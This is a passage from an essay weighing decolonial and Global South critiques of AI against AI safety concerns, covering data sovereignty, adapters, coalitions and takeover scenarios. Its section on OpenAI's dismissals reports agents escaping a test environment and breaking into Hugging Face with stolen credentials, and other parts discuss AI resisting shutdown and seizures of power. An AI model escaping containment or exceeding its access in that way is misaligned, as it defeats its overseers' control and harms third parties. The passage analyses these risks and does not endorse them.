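Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from ten African states and the African Union, along with national AI strategies. Every government presented AI mainly as a means of development. When they discussed risk, they meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or jobs. They gave little attention to concentrated power and increasingly capable frontier systems, although Morocco stressed the risks of advanced AI more than the others did.

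A finance minister could defend this as sensible budgeting, since clinics and schools need the money now. Iluobe and Selvan answer that disinformation and surveillance are already happening, but those are largely the risks governments do discuss. Their better answer is that choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse, and if a country waits, others may make them first. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

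Other writers from the Global South want a different idea of safety. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, the Kenyan policy researcher Orembo (2026) distinguishes "model risks", such as deception or help with biological weapons, from "deployment risks", which depend on the institutions that use a system. A credit-scoring program may shut out informal workers even if it passed every safety test in California. Orembo calls fears about the most advanced models legitimate but says ordinary systems already threaten more livelihoods. According to Orembo, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South. One of the UN panel's examples was a machine translation that rendered antibiotics as insecticides.

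Indian sources are divided too. *Astra* (2026) sorts the risks of AI in India's public digital services into 37 classes. It leaves out catastrophic risks because it considers them speculative in current Indian deployments, though it says they merit serious inquiry. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw welcomes thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but links safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

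Some of those who take catastrophe seriously have ties to the communities that critics distrust. Abungu is affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Iluobe and Selvan thank people they met at an effective altruism conference. Anyone can check their points about foreign reserves, health workers and data centers, including a critic who may suspect that they have adopted a Northern agenda. A critic who ignored those points because of these ties would be dismissing African scholars while complaining that they are absent from the debate.

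### How the answer changes with severity

If AI killed everyone, exposure and vulnerability would be at their maximum in every country, as with the extreme hazards that Liu and his co-authors set aside. Most of the dead would be in the Global South, but only because most people live there. Younger populations, such as Nigeria's, would lose more years of life per person than older ones, such as Italy's. But nobody would have a better chance of survival, so on that measure the poor would not suffer most. Ireri and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about misalignment. They think that because AI systems in Africa encounter situations unlike their training data, conditions there are more likely to expose failures that could happen anywhere than to produce distinctively African ones.

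In a catastrophe short of extinction, whether the poor would suffer most depends on the hazard. An engineered pandemic would overwhelm health systems in sub-Saharan Africa sooner than Switzerland's. Yet Covid-19 was far deadlier for the old than for the young, so Africa's young population gave it some protection. That would become a disadvantage if a virus mainly killed young adults. A cyberattack would do the most immediate damage where hospitals, banks and water systems all depend on computers, usually in rich countries, though poor countries would probably recover more slowly. In an economic collapse, families without savings would be the first to go hungry, even though shareholders would lose the most money.

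A takeover by a small group of people raises a different problem. Lechuga López and Lara (2026), in *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, point out that colonial rulers, for all their brutality, needed the labor of the people they ruled, and workers who are needed can strike. If machines did nearly all the work, the owners might want only a country's land and minerals, and its people would have little left to bargain with. Lechuga López and Lara think a milder version is more likely, in which AI systems that allocate credit, insurance and contracts pass over people without digital records. Being refused a loan then leaves a street trader with even fewer records, making another refusal more likely.

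They expect wealthy people in the Global South to stay connected to the new economy, so who loses out would depend on class as well as country. A software millionaire in Bangalore might keep her influence while a warehouse worker in Ohio lost his. But the more control people lost to AI systems, the less even her wealth would protect her, since property is worth something only as long as whoever holds power respects it.

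### Lowering the hazard or the vulnerability

Unequal exposure can support the existential-risk framing as well as count against it. In the invented example, halving the chance of a payment failure would spare 2,250 people a year in expectation in the rich country and 10,000 in the poor one. If catastrophes short of extinction hit the poor hardest, work that makes them less likely helps the poor most, even if the people doing it are rich and don't have countries like Kenya in mind.

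Halving vulnerability in the poor country, for instance with food stores and emergency cash, would also spare 10,000 people. These measures would help in droughts and ordinary bank failures too, but they would do almost nothing against a hazard that kills everyone. Southern governments can build up food stores, while companies in California and China largely control how dangerous AI systems are. Critics can fairly say that the existential-risk framing neglects food stores, though Abungu and colleagues can fairly reply that a country that builds only food stores leaves control of the larger danger to others.

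Precautions also burden some people more than others. *The LLM Mirage*, a paper on AI weapons controls (2026), argues that rules based on computing power hold back Southern developers and don't cover the simpler surveillance tools that exporters sell to Southern governments. The second complaint is stronger, since few Southern developers train models large enough to trigger such rules. A general pause could harm poor people more than rich people, because a village without a doctor has more to gain from a good medical AI than a suburb with three clinics. Whether the pause would still be in the villagers' interest depends on how much it lowered the risk and how long it lasted.

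Better evidence would settle some of these questions. Researchers could compare how the same software failure affected people of different incomes in several countries, counting missed meals and untreated illnesses as well as financial losses. They could test medical AI in clinics with power cuts and in languages its developers rarely use. They would need to actively look for harm, because places without strong regulators or newspapers report fewer incidents. Orembo reports a similar warning from Costa Rica's science minister, who told a UN meeting in July 2026 that concentrated AI infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about its risks.

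Nobody has such records for a takeover. The closest comparison may be states whose rulers live on oil revenue and depend little on their citizens' taxes or labor. How those rulers have treated people who could not threaten them is some guide to what the owners of fully automated economies might do.

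## What feminist, decolonial and Indigenous critics propose

The critics propose changes to how researchers work, which systems they build, who controls data and who makes the rules. Few of these changes aim to prevent extinction, and most could be worth adopting even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. But anyone who would put these proposals ahead of the AI safety agenda also needs to know what the proposals would do about a severe catastrophe.

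### Three tactics for AI researchers

The first of three tactics Mohamed and colleagues propose is critical technical practice, an idea they take from the computer scientist Philip Agre. People who build AI systems would question their own assumptions throughout the work, instead of leaving this to an ethics review at the end. For example, a team building the program that selected American patients for extra care would have asked, before training it, whose illnesses past medical spending fails to reflect. Researchers can also use AI to examine existing institutions. One project the paper cites used it to look for disparities in deaths and psychiatric readmissions by race, gender and type of insurance.

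The second tactic is reverse tutelage, in which people at the centers of power should learn from those outside. They can do this through dialogue, documentation of what a dataset or model leaves out, and joint design. In one case, people affected by a program that scored comments for toxicity exposed its limitations, and the developers improved and documented later releases.

The third tactic is to renew political communities so that people can shape, contest and reverse the uses of AI that affect them. Mohamed and colleagues contrast this with a New Zealand government project that used predictive algorithms in child welfare and initially targeted Māori families. The groups they name as models already existed in 2020 and include Data for Black Lives, Queer in AI and the Deep Learning Indaba, a gathering of African machine-learning researchers.

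The paper asks researchers to discuss "social safety" alongside technical safety, but it doesn't explain how its tactics would prevent a loss of control. The first tactic could help by exposing assumptions that a whole field shares, such as the belief that nobody can halt a dangerous technology. Reverse tutelage is less suited to the problem because it depends on people who have experienced a failure and can report it. Developers can correct a toxicity filter in the next release, but they may be unable to correct a system that has escaped their control.

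### Systems with a defined task

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant for every task. They want researchers to choose clearly defined tasks instead and work out safety procedures for each one. A developer would specify what a system is for, who will use it and under what conditions, then test it for that use.

Speech transcription shows how this works. Testers compare the program's output with a correct transcript and calculate the word error rate,

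(*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*,

where *S* is the number of wrong words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of added words and *N* the number of words in the correct transcript. They can repeat the test for old and young speakers or for each dialect, and a court or clinic can decide how many errors it will tolerate.

Hanna and Bender, who host a podcast critical of AI hype, attribute to Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and others the objection that general AI is "unscoped technology, and therefore an invalid engineering goal". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) recommends that the field set specific goals, pursue several kinds at once and let more communities help choose them. The journalist Karen Hao, at a conference described in MIT's *What's the right path for AI?*, called for a move away from ever larger models and data centers, saying "this scale is unnecessary".

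Of all the critics' proposals, this one would reduce severe risk the most. A transcription program can't plan, deceive its operators or copy itself to another computer. The first premise of the case for AI catastrophe is that developers will build systems able to overpower human institutions. If everyone built only systems like the transcription program, that premise would be false, and nobody would have to work out how to give a powerful system the right goals.

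But a well-defined task can still be dangerous. Finding weaknesses in software is well defined and researchers can test it, but a program that excels at it could help someone shut down a power grid. Other tasks are easy to define but require broad abilities, such as doing everything a software engineer does. A rule to prevent loss of control would therefore have to limit systems' abilities as well as their stated purposes.

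The larger difficulty is that everyone would have to comply. Gebru and Torres address researchers, who cannot stop a company that finds general systems more profitable. They answer that the race to general AI is a choice made by particular people, not an inevitable result of progress. If so, governments could forbid it, but the law would resemble the halt demanded by campaigners who fear extinction. Official guidance has so far been much milder. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights was not binding, and according to Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, it recommended audits by independent institutions and narrow limits on the use of data.

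### Te Hiku Media and control over data

Indigenous data sovereignty means that Indigenous peoples decide who may collect, keep and use information about them, including recordings of their languages. The best-known example in AI is Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five tribes. The station explains its approach in *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, a 2022 article written under its full name, Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika.

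The station had thousands of hours of archived recordings, many featuring elders who grew up speaking Māori, but few people knew the language well enough to transcribe them. To train a program to do it, Te Hiku needed recordings with matching text. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) reports that Te Hiku asked people to read prepared sentences aloud, which even learners could do, and offered $5,000 to the community group that submitted the most. Within ten days, about 2,500 people had contributed 310 hours. Developers of English systems typically use thousands of hours, but Te Hiku reached 86% accuracy by building on an open model from the Mozilla Foundation. By 2024 its tools had reached 92%, according to Scoop (2024).

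Te Hiku holds the recordings under a license based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and does not claim to own them. The license requires users to respect Māori customs and return any benefit to the people the data came from. Te Hiku also declines to publish the data for anyone to use. Most Māori lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, the station argues, so giving it away would allow them to be "colonised digitally".

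Other institutions have accepted similar terms. In 2024, the public broadcaster RNZ gave Te Hiku access to recordings on the condition that they be reused only as the two had agreed. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organization had yet used Te Hiku's license and that people doubted whether anyone could enforce it. *AI and the Epistemologies of the South* (Santos, 2024) quotes a later statement by Te Hiku's language project, Papa Reo, announcing that a government department and a social enterprise had adopted the license.

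Public money has paid for much of this work. Papa Reo's main grant runs for seven years from 2020, so it is near its end (Scoop, *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*). In May 2026 the government set aside NZ$48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting in general (Potaka, 2026, *Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*). The idea is also spreading within New Zealand. A team at the University of Waikato built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings, and *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reports a new partnership that aims to base AI on Māori customs. A Cook Islands researcher built on Te Hiku's data to make a model of a related language, which reached roughly 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of recordings.

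Te Hiku's tools come close to what several critics want. They have a defined purpose, the community can test them, and the people who supplied the data can withhold consent. It is hard to imagine such a system taking over, and Te Hiku could switch off the computer, which it keeps on its own premises.

The license does not bind a developer who never asks for the data. ChatGPT already answers questions in fluent standard Māori, as IEEE Spectrum's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech’s Values* (2026) notes, although OpenAI has not signed Te Hiku's license. *Dame Hinewehi Mohi* (Husband, 2026) reports that AI companies used well-known New Zealand and Australian songs without permission. At a summit in November 2026, the Māori technologist Amber Craig urged Māori to keep their data from companies that "don't care about us", according to *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for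 Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026). Even perfect enforcement would do little about severe risk, because a large model trained without Māori text would be just as good at breaking into computers, even though it would write worse Māori.

Te Hiku also depends on the industry it wants to be independent of. The station's model uses software from the chip company Nvidia, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, a page on Nvidia's own site. The Pulitzer Center reports that Te Hiku will need technology companies as partners if it wants Māori voice assistants on people's phones. Santos doubts that anyone can pursue anti-colonial aims with tools designed for the opposite purpose. He also describes a more radical alternative, in which communities keep some knowledge oral and some parts of life free of AI, but he admits that this would expose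 them to further discrimination. It would also not protect them from a catastrophe, since people who never use a computer may still depend on a computer-controlled water system.

### Indigenous protocols and Ubuntu

The *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), edited by the artist and technologist Jason Edward Lewis, came out of workshops that Indigenous researchers and artists held in Hawaii in 2019. It recommends that designers start with a particular community, follow that community's rules for how people should treat one another, and take responsibility for everything that goes into a system, including the minerals in its hardware. One prototype, Hua Kiʻi, recognizes objects in photographs and gives their Hawaiian names.

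Some critics also ask whether people might have obligations to AI systems, since several Indigenous traditions recognize relationships with animals, rivers and stones. This differs from the usual view of AI as a tool or a rival. Treating a system as kin would not make it safe, but a person can have duties to something dangerous and still keep it at a distance.

Lewis now helps lead Abundant Intelligences, a research program that develops AI from Indigenous ways of knowing. It has about C$23 million in Canadian public funding over six years, which lets researchers test ideas that the position paper only outlined. But Lewis points out that most Indigenous communities are smaller than the Māori and can't expect the "happy accidents" that helped Te Hiku, such as having enough speakers and data scientists.

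Sabelo Mhlambi applies the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu to AI. In *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020), he argues that Western thinkers defined personhood by rationality and that AI's designers inherited this idea. A lender that followed Mhlambi would ask how its credit-scoring program affects families and market traders who rely on each other, as well as whether it predicts each applicant's repayments correctly.

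In Ubuntu thought, relationships make people persons. Its followers therefore have strong reasons to oppose both human extinction and rule by machines that leaves people no say over their common life, because either would destroy those relationships. Ubuntu offers less help with the technical problem of training a model to value human relationships and finding out whether the training worked.

### Many sets of values instead of one

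In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023), who writes as an IBM researcher and a Hindu, makes a proposal about that training. He objects that companies decide what is right and wrong for their models' users, usually on the basis of Western philosophy, and present the result as universal. Anthropic, for example, used an instruction to choose the "more ethical and moral" response without specifying whose ethics it meant.

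Varshney requires that models be open enough for local developers to adapt, and that adapting them be cheap. Values should come from the communities that will use a system, and people should be able to express those values through stories, music or ritual as well as commands. He draws on *viśeṣa-dharma*, a Hindu idea of right conduct that depends on a person's role and situation. For example, a doctor who believes in telling the truth may lie to spare a patient from shock.

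To make adaptation cheap, Varshney relies on an existing technique called low-rank adaptation. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers. Instead of changing a table *W* directly, a developer adds the product of two thin tables, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*.

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. A community could therefore train an add-on, called an adapter, without the computing power needed to retrain the whole model. Public libraries would collect these adapters, and a program called an orchestrator would choose among them according to the situation.

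Parts of this plan exist. Jacaranda Health, a charity in East Africa, further trained Meta's Llama 2 model on 322 million Swahili tokens (words or fragments of words), then taught it to answer questions about health and farming. The resulting model, UlizaLlama, is one step toward a messaging service for pregnant women and new mothers. But when Varshney wrote, nobody had demonstrated the orchestrator with a large language model, and a public library of adapters had attracted few users.

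In response to the concern that people will misuse models with few controls, Varshney cites work arguing that open models add negligibly to existing risks. He regards warnings against open models as paternalism that decolonial thinkers should dismantle. He also notes that further training can undo a model's alignment. This is useful to a community that rejects a company's values, but equally useful to someone who wants help with a weapon. Whether the added risk is negligible depends on what a model can do, so an answer from 2023 doesn't settle the question for later models. People in Nairobi also have as much reason as people in New York to want safeguards against biological weapons.

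The proposal also needs a way to resolve conflicts between values. Suppose a hospital's rules require doctors to tell patients about a fatal illness, but a patient's family follows a custom of withholding such news. Whichever adapter the orchestrator applies, it will violate one of the two values. Varshney suggests letting people deliberate until their values fit together, or using voting methods and algorithms that learn from comparisons. Somebody still has to choose the voting method and decide who counts as a member of the community.

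An adapter trained on "the community's values" could reflect those of its most powerful members. Varshney acknowledges that critics object to Hindu thought because of the oppression of Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy, and because of its patriarchal texts. He also condemns Hindu nationalists who use decolonial arguments to justify attacks on Muslims.

Varshney considers extinction a remote risk but says his approach would allow systems that avoid it as well as systems that listen to vulnerable people. He doesn't explain how. Hindu thought includes common duties, such as not harming living beings, and one of these could forbid an AI system to resist being switched off. But in his account particular duties can justify exceptions to common ones, as when a soldier who believes in nonviolence kills in battle. Safety researchers would want a rule against resisting shutdown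 from which the system couldn't exempt itself.

### A say in the rules

Other proposals concern who governs AI. Marie-Therese Png, one of Mohamed's co-authors, describes three roles for people from the Global South in *At the Tensions of South and North* (2022). They can challenge institutions that exclude them, contribute expertise on how risks appear where they live, and offer other forms of governance, such as cooperation among Southern countries. India, Indonesia and South Africa took the first role at the 2019 summit of the G20, a group of large economies. According to Mohamed and colleagues, they refused to sign a declaration on international data flows because it didn't reflect their interests.

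A country that refuses to sign an agreement avoids endorsing rules it dislikes, but it doesn't stop the signatories from acting. This limits how much the roles Png describes can help against a dangerous system built in California or China. Southern negotiators could still improve an international agreement on such systems, for instance by insisting that it cover disasters that would ruin a small economy but fall below a fixed dollar threshold.

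In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's science office, ask for a change within AI safety itself. They wrote as Britain committed £100 million to a new taskforce on advanced models, more than ten times the grant for Papa Reo. They argue that technical research alone is inadequate and that limiting both current and potential dangers requires a "sociotechnical" approach, which examines an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. They also note that companies were investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products.

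Anthropic's account of its 2026 security incidents supports these critics, since the company blamed its own operational security as well as faults in its models. A purely technical review might have missed the security problems, but better management would not have removed the faults in the models. For severe risks, the sociotechnical approach therefore works best as an addition to technical research. Researchers would examine, for example, whether staff can report a danger without losing their jobs and whether anyone outside the company can stop a release.

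Some researchers have taken up the idea. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* says that safety and ethics researchers both want AI to have beneficial outcomes, and suggests topics that build on this overlap. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should cover all harms from AI and judge each effort to prevent them on its merits. Under that definition, bias would be a safety problem, but a funder would still have to compare a project on bias with one on loss of control.

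New organizations can also change who does the research. Black in AI, which Gebru co-founded, supports Black researchers across AI. A newer network, Black in AI Safety and Ethics, tries to bring Black people into both AI safety and AI ethics. It could help connect researchers in the two fields, who seldom write papers together. Its existence is also evidence against the assumption that Black researchers must choose between working on discrimination and working on catastrophe.

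### When consultation takes more than it gives

Critics acknowledge that companies can use participation for their own purposes. Mohamed and colleagues warn of "predatory inclusion", in which an institution includes marginalized people on terms that exploit them. *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), by Mona Sloane and colleagues, points out that people already do unpaid work for AI, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Mollema warns that reformers can co-opt calls for decolonization and remove their radical content. Even Black in AI has drawn this criticism. Santos cites the scholar Yarden Katz, who says that the group shares its corporate sponsors' view that AI can benefit everyone.

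A developer could invite twenty community leaders to a workshop, record their stories, photograph them for its annual report and then release the product it had already planned. The leaders would have given the developer free data and the appearance of consent. Te Hiku's directors raised a similar objection when companies such as Duolingo began seeking Māori recordings for language lessons. One director, Keoni Mahelona, compared this to "taking our land and selling it back to us".

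The critics propose giving communities control instead of asking for their opinions. Te Hiku decides which projects may use its data, and it has dismissed data scientists who mainly wanted access to the recordings. Participation is more than symbolic if participants can stop a project and share in its earnings, and if someone can enforce both rights.

This answer is harder to apply to a system that might endanger everyone, because every community is then affected. If each community could veto such a system, one refusal would stop it. If 100 communities decided independently and each was 99% likely to agree, the chance that all of them would agree would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. People who expect a catastrophe may see that as a good reason for a veto, but a veto would also block many useful systems, including medical ones that poor countries want. A majority vote would let more of them through,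 but it would let most of the world accept a risk on behalf of those who refused. Under either rule, developers would have to obey the result, and no existing body can make them do so in every country.

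## Corporate power as common ground with AI safety advocates

Most of the critics' proposals would need the consent of the few companies that build the most advanced AI, or a government willing to overrule them. AI safety advocates face the same obstacle. They explain the companies' power differently from the critics but object to much of the same conduct. Since 2025, some of them have campaigned alongside the critics' allies.

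### Minerals, data and labor

In a 2023 article, Muldoon and Wu explain the AI industry through what Quijano called the "colonial matrix of power", the linked forms of control that outlasted colonial rule. They focus on control of the economy and of knowledge. Miners in countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo dig up metals for computers, and Africa supplies about 60% of the world's tantalum. Developers copy text and images from the internet, often without permission. Workers in India, Pakistan, the Philippines and elsewhere sort and label this material, usually for piece rates and often without an employment contract. Western technology companies keep most of the profits and the best-paid jobs.

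Sama, a San Francisco company, employed Kenyan workers to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI, which used the labels to make ChatGPT less toxic. A 2023 investigation by Billy Perrigo in *Time* found that the workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, while the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. They read descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture during nine-hour shifts. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, which Sama said also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have lifted 50,000 people out of poverty. The case is awkward for both OpenAI and safety advocates because making the product safer for its users meant exposing other people to harm.

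Muldoon and Wu argue that claims of universality hide whose data and labor go into AI systems. Companies present their systems as general and neutral, but 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a dataset used worldwide to train image recognition, came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Calling these systems general obscures that imbalance and makes them look like the work of engineers alone. The platforms that distribute labeling tasks add to this impression by keeping workers anonymous.

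This account is better at explaining where the work goes than why companies behave as they do. A firm that wants to cut costs will look for cheap labor whatever its country's past, but British rule helps explain why it can find low-paid English speakers in Nairobi. Muldoon and Wu themselves warn against treating everything Western as bad, and point out that China, which European powers once exploited, now pursues its own expansion.

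### Races, coups and gradual disempowerment

Safety advocates usually start with competition between companies. In an invented example, two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each decides whether to spend $5 billion on safety tests. If they make the same choice, they split the market equally. If only one skips the tests, it releases its product first and takes $80 billion. Each company that skips the tests adds a 2% chance of an accident that costs the public $2 trillion.

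| One company's expected gain, in billions | Rival tests | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| It tests | $45 | $15 |
| It skips tests and pays for no accidents | $80 | $50 |
| It skips tests and pays for accidents in full | $40 | $10 |
| It skips tests and can pay at most $500 billion | $70 | $40 |

If companies don't pay for accidents, each does better by skipping safety tests, whatever its rival does. Full liability makes testing the better choice. But a company with $500 billion in assets can't pay $2 trillion in damages, so the most it can lose is too little to change its choice. Liability therefore works better for harms a company can afford to compensate, such as data workers' trauma or an unfair rejection by hiring software, than for catastrophes. This is a good reason for safety advocates to also ask for outside tests before release, or for a halt.

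Another worry is that a few people could use AI to seize power and keep it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and that AI systems could replace these soldiers and officials. The head of a company or a government could then carry out a coup with very few accomplices.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over economies and states without a coup or a machine rebellion. According to the paper, these systems serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because the systems need human work. Labor receives about 60% of American national income, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI works better and more cheaply than people do,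 companies that keep humans in charge will lose to companies that don't. People will then lose their wages and the influence that came with them. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens, and rich companies can use their money to sway laws and public opinion in their favor. Eventually people may be unable to secure even food and shelter.

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection is somewhat weaker now that AI has kept improving, but a war or a political decision could still interrupt progress.

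Kulveit and colleagues use coffee to show how well the present economy works. People in rich areas can reliably buy it because farmers, shippers and baristas all find it worthwhile to supply it. They concede in a footnote that the coffee trade has market problems, such as monopolies, and they leave aside whether such systems are just. A decolonial critic would begin with the farmer, who often grows a crop that colonial planters introduced and receives a small part of the price. The system has never served her very well, but it has depended on her harvest, which gives her some bargaining power that she could lose if Kulveit and colleagues are right.

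| | Main cause | Who suffers | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonial matrix of power | Inequalities left by colonial rule, which companies exploit | Workers and communities in the Global South, already | Control by those workers and communities |
| Race between companies | Competition that rewards cutting corners on safety | Potentially everyone | Outside tests, liability or a pause |
| Seizure of power | AI that can replace soldiers and officials | Everyone outside the ruling group | Checks on who commands the most capable systems |
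| Gradual disempowerment | AI that outcompetes people in most roles | Most people, as the economy and the state stop needing them | Regulation, international coordination and research on human influence |

In all four accounts, companies or rulers gain by imposing burdens on people who can't refuse them. But a remedy for one problem can leave another unsolved. A company could test every model for years while paying its data workers $1.32 an hour, and raising their pay wouldn't by itself prevent the company from losing control of its models.

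### Who has signed what

In July 2025, more than 90 organizations launched the People's AI Action Plan against the Trump administration's industry-backed AI policy. The coalition wanted teachers, workers and affected communities to decide how AI is used, and whether some kinds should be used at all. AI Now Institute's list of members includes AI Now itself, Gebru's DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and the National Organization for Women, but not the Future of Life Institute, PauseAI or Encode, a youth-led AI policy group.

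Three months later, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its introduction mentions economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties before it mentions extinction.

More than 71,000 people have signed. The Future of Life Institute highlights scientists such as Hinton and Bengio, along with business leaders, artists and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* adds Mary Robinson, a former UN human rights chief, and the Pope's AI adviser. None of the leading feminist and decolonial critics of AI appear in either list, although that doesn't prove that any of them refused to sign. Ekō, a campaign group that belongs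 to the People's AI Action Plan coalition, collected 5,000 of the signatures.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the call for a prohibition and adds many demands that the critics share. Its signers want independent oversight instead of industry self-regulation, legal liability for developers, testing of chatbots before release, and an end to AI monopolies. In the organizers' poll of 1,004 likely voters, 72% thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, an announcement for the Future of Life Institute, Hardin (2026) presents the signers as a coalition of faith groups, conservatives, unions and progressives.

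PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, signed the declaration. So did the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. AI Now, DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League are not among the organizations listed. Some feminists may not want to be associated with Bannon or the conservative Institute for Family Studies, and the declaration's clause against legal personhood for AI fits badly with Indigenous proposals to treat some systems as kin.

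Safety groups have also joined an appeal about present harms. In spring 2026 some 40 organizations sent Congress a letter asking it to protect workers from discrimination, surveillance and job losses caused by AI. Encode signed alongside the National Black Worker Center, the National Domestic Workers Alliance and Data & Society, a research institute on technology's social effects. The Future of Life Institute added its name after the letter was sent, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The letter does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

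At least nine organizations signed both the People's AI Action Plan and the declaration. Four of them also signed the workers' letter: the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer group Public Citizen, the investor group Open MIC and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy. The alliance therefore depends largely on unions and consumer groups, which can oppose AI companies without taking a position on whether AI threatens extinction. Few signers in either American coalition come from the Global South. Encode did better at including the Global South, with a petition that brought together the heads of the Center for AI Safety, India's Internet Freedom Foundation and the Somali Human Rights Organization.

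The declaration does not include whistleblower protection, but the idea has support from both sides. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing staff for reporting catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to certain managers. Encode sponsored the bill with a sister organization of Economic Security California, which belongs to the People's AI Action Plan coalition.

### AlgorithmWatch's middle position

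Loi and colleagues, writing for AlgorithmWatch, accept that future people matter but object to making general AI the sole focus of policy. They argue that once officials treat its arrival as inevitable, they stop asking whether anyone should build it and ask only how to align it with human values. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence would agree, since they also deny that it has to be built.

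The paper also proposes a path to catastrophe that longtermists tend to neglect, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and governments that can't cooperate can't deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this path about as plausible as misalignment but give no probability for either. If they are right, even someone who cares only about extinction has reason to support AlgorithmWatch's work, which includes assessing how AI systems affect people's rights and investigating how data workers are treated.

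But Loi and colleagues are pessimistic about cooperation, calling genuine dialogue "impossible" as long as longtermists let expected future lives override everything else. Dialogue may be impossible with a funder who gives every dollar to whatever most reduces extinction risk, but that isn't true of everyone who fears AI. A person can fear a takeover for the sake of people alive today, and the groups that signed the workers' letter didn't have to weigh a warehouse worker's privacy against trillions of future lives.

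They also argue that concern about extinction suits companies because it doesn't threaten their business, but a prohibition on superintelligence plainly would.

### OpenAI's dismissals

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. By October 1, newspapers had reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

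OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details. Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

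The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. They deny leaking to the press and say the rules for the investigation were still being written while they worked. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. By their account, she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors employee-like access, to ensure its models can still be monitored, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

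Outsiders can't tell from these accounts whether anyone broke a reasonable rule. But the dispute shows how much of OpenAI's oversight depends on the company itself, which wrote the policies, investigated the staff and decided what to tell the public. Critics of the industry drew a similar lesson when Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020. Progressives also took up the OpenAI case. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* (2026) quotes a campaigner who complained that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was allegedly firing "the very people hired to keep us safe".

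The word "whistleblowers" may not fit, since the three say they were doing their assigned work with approved partners. SB 53 also might not protect them, because it doesn't cover reports made to outside evaluators such as METR. Extending the law to cover independent auditors would help safety staff, and also covering reports of discrimination or abuse of contractors would help people like Gebru and the workers in Nairobi.

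### Anthropic's shares

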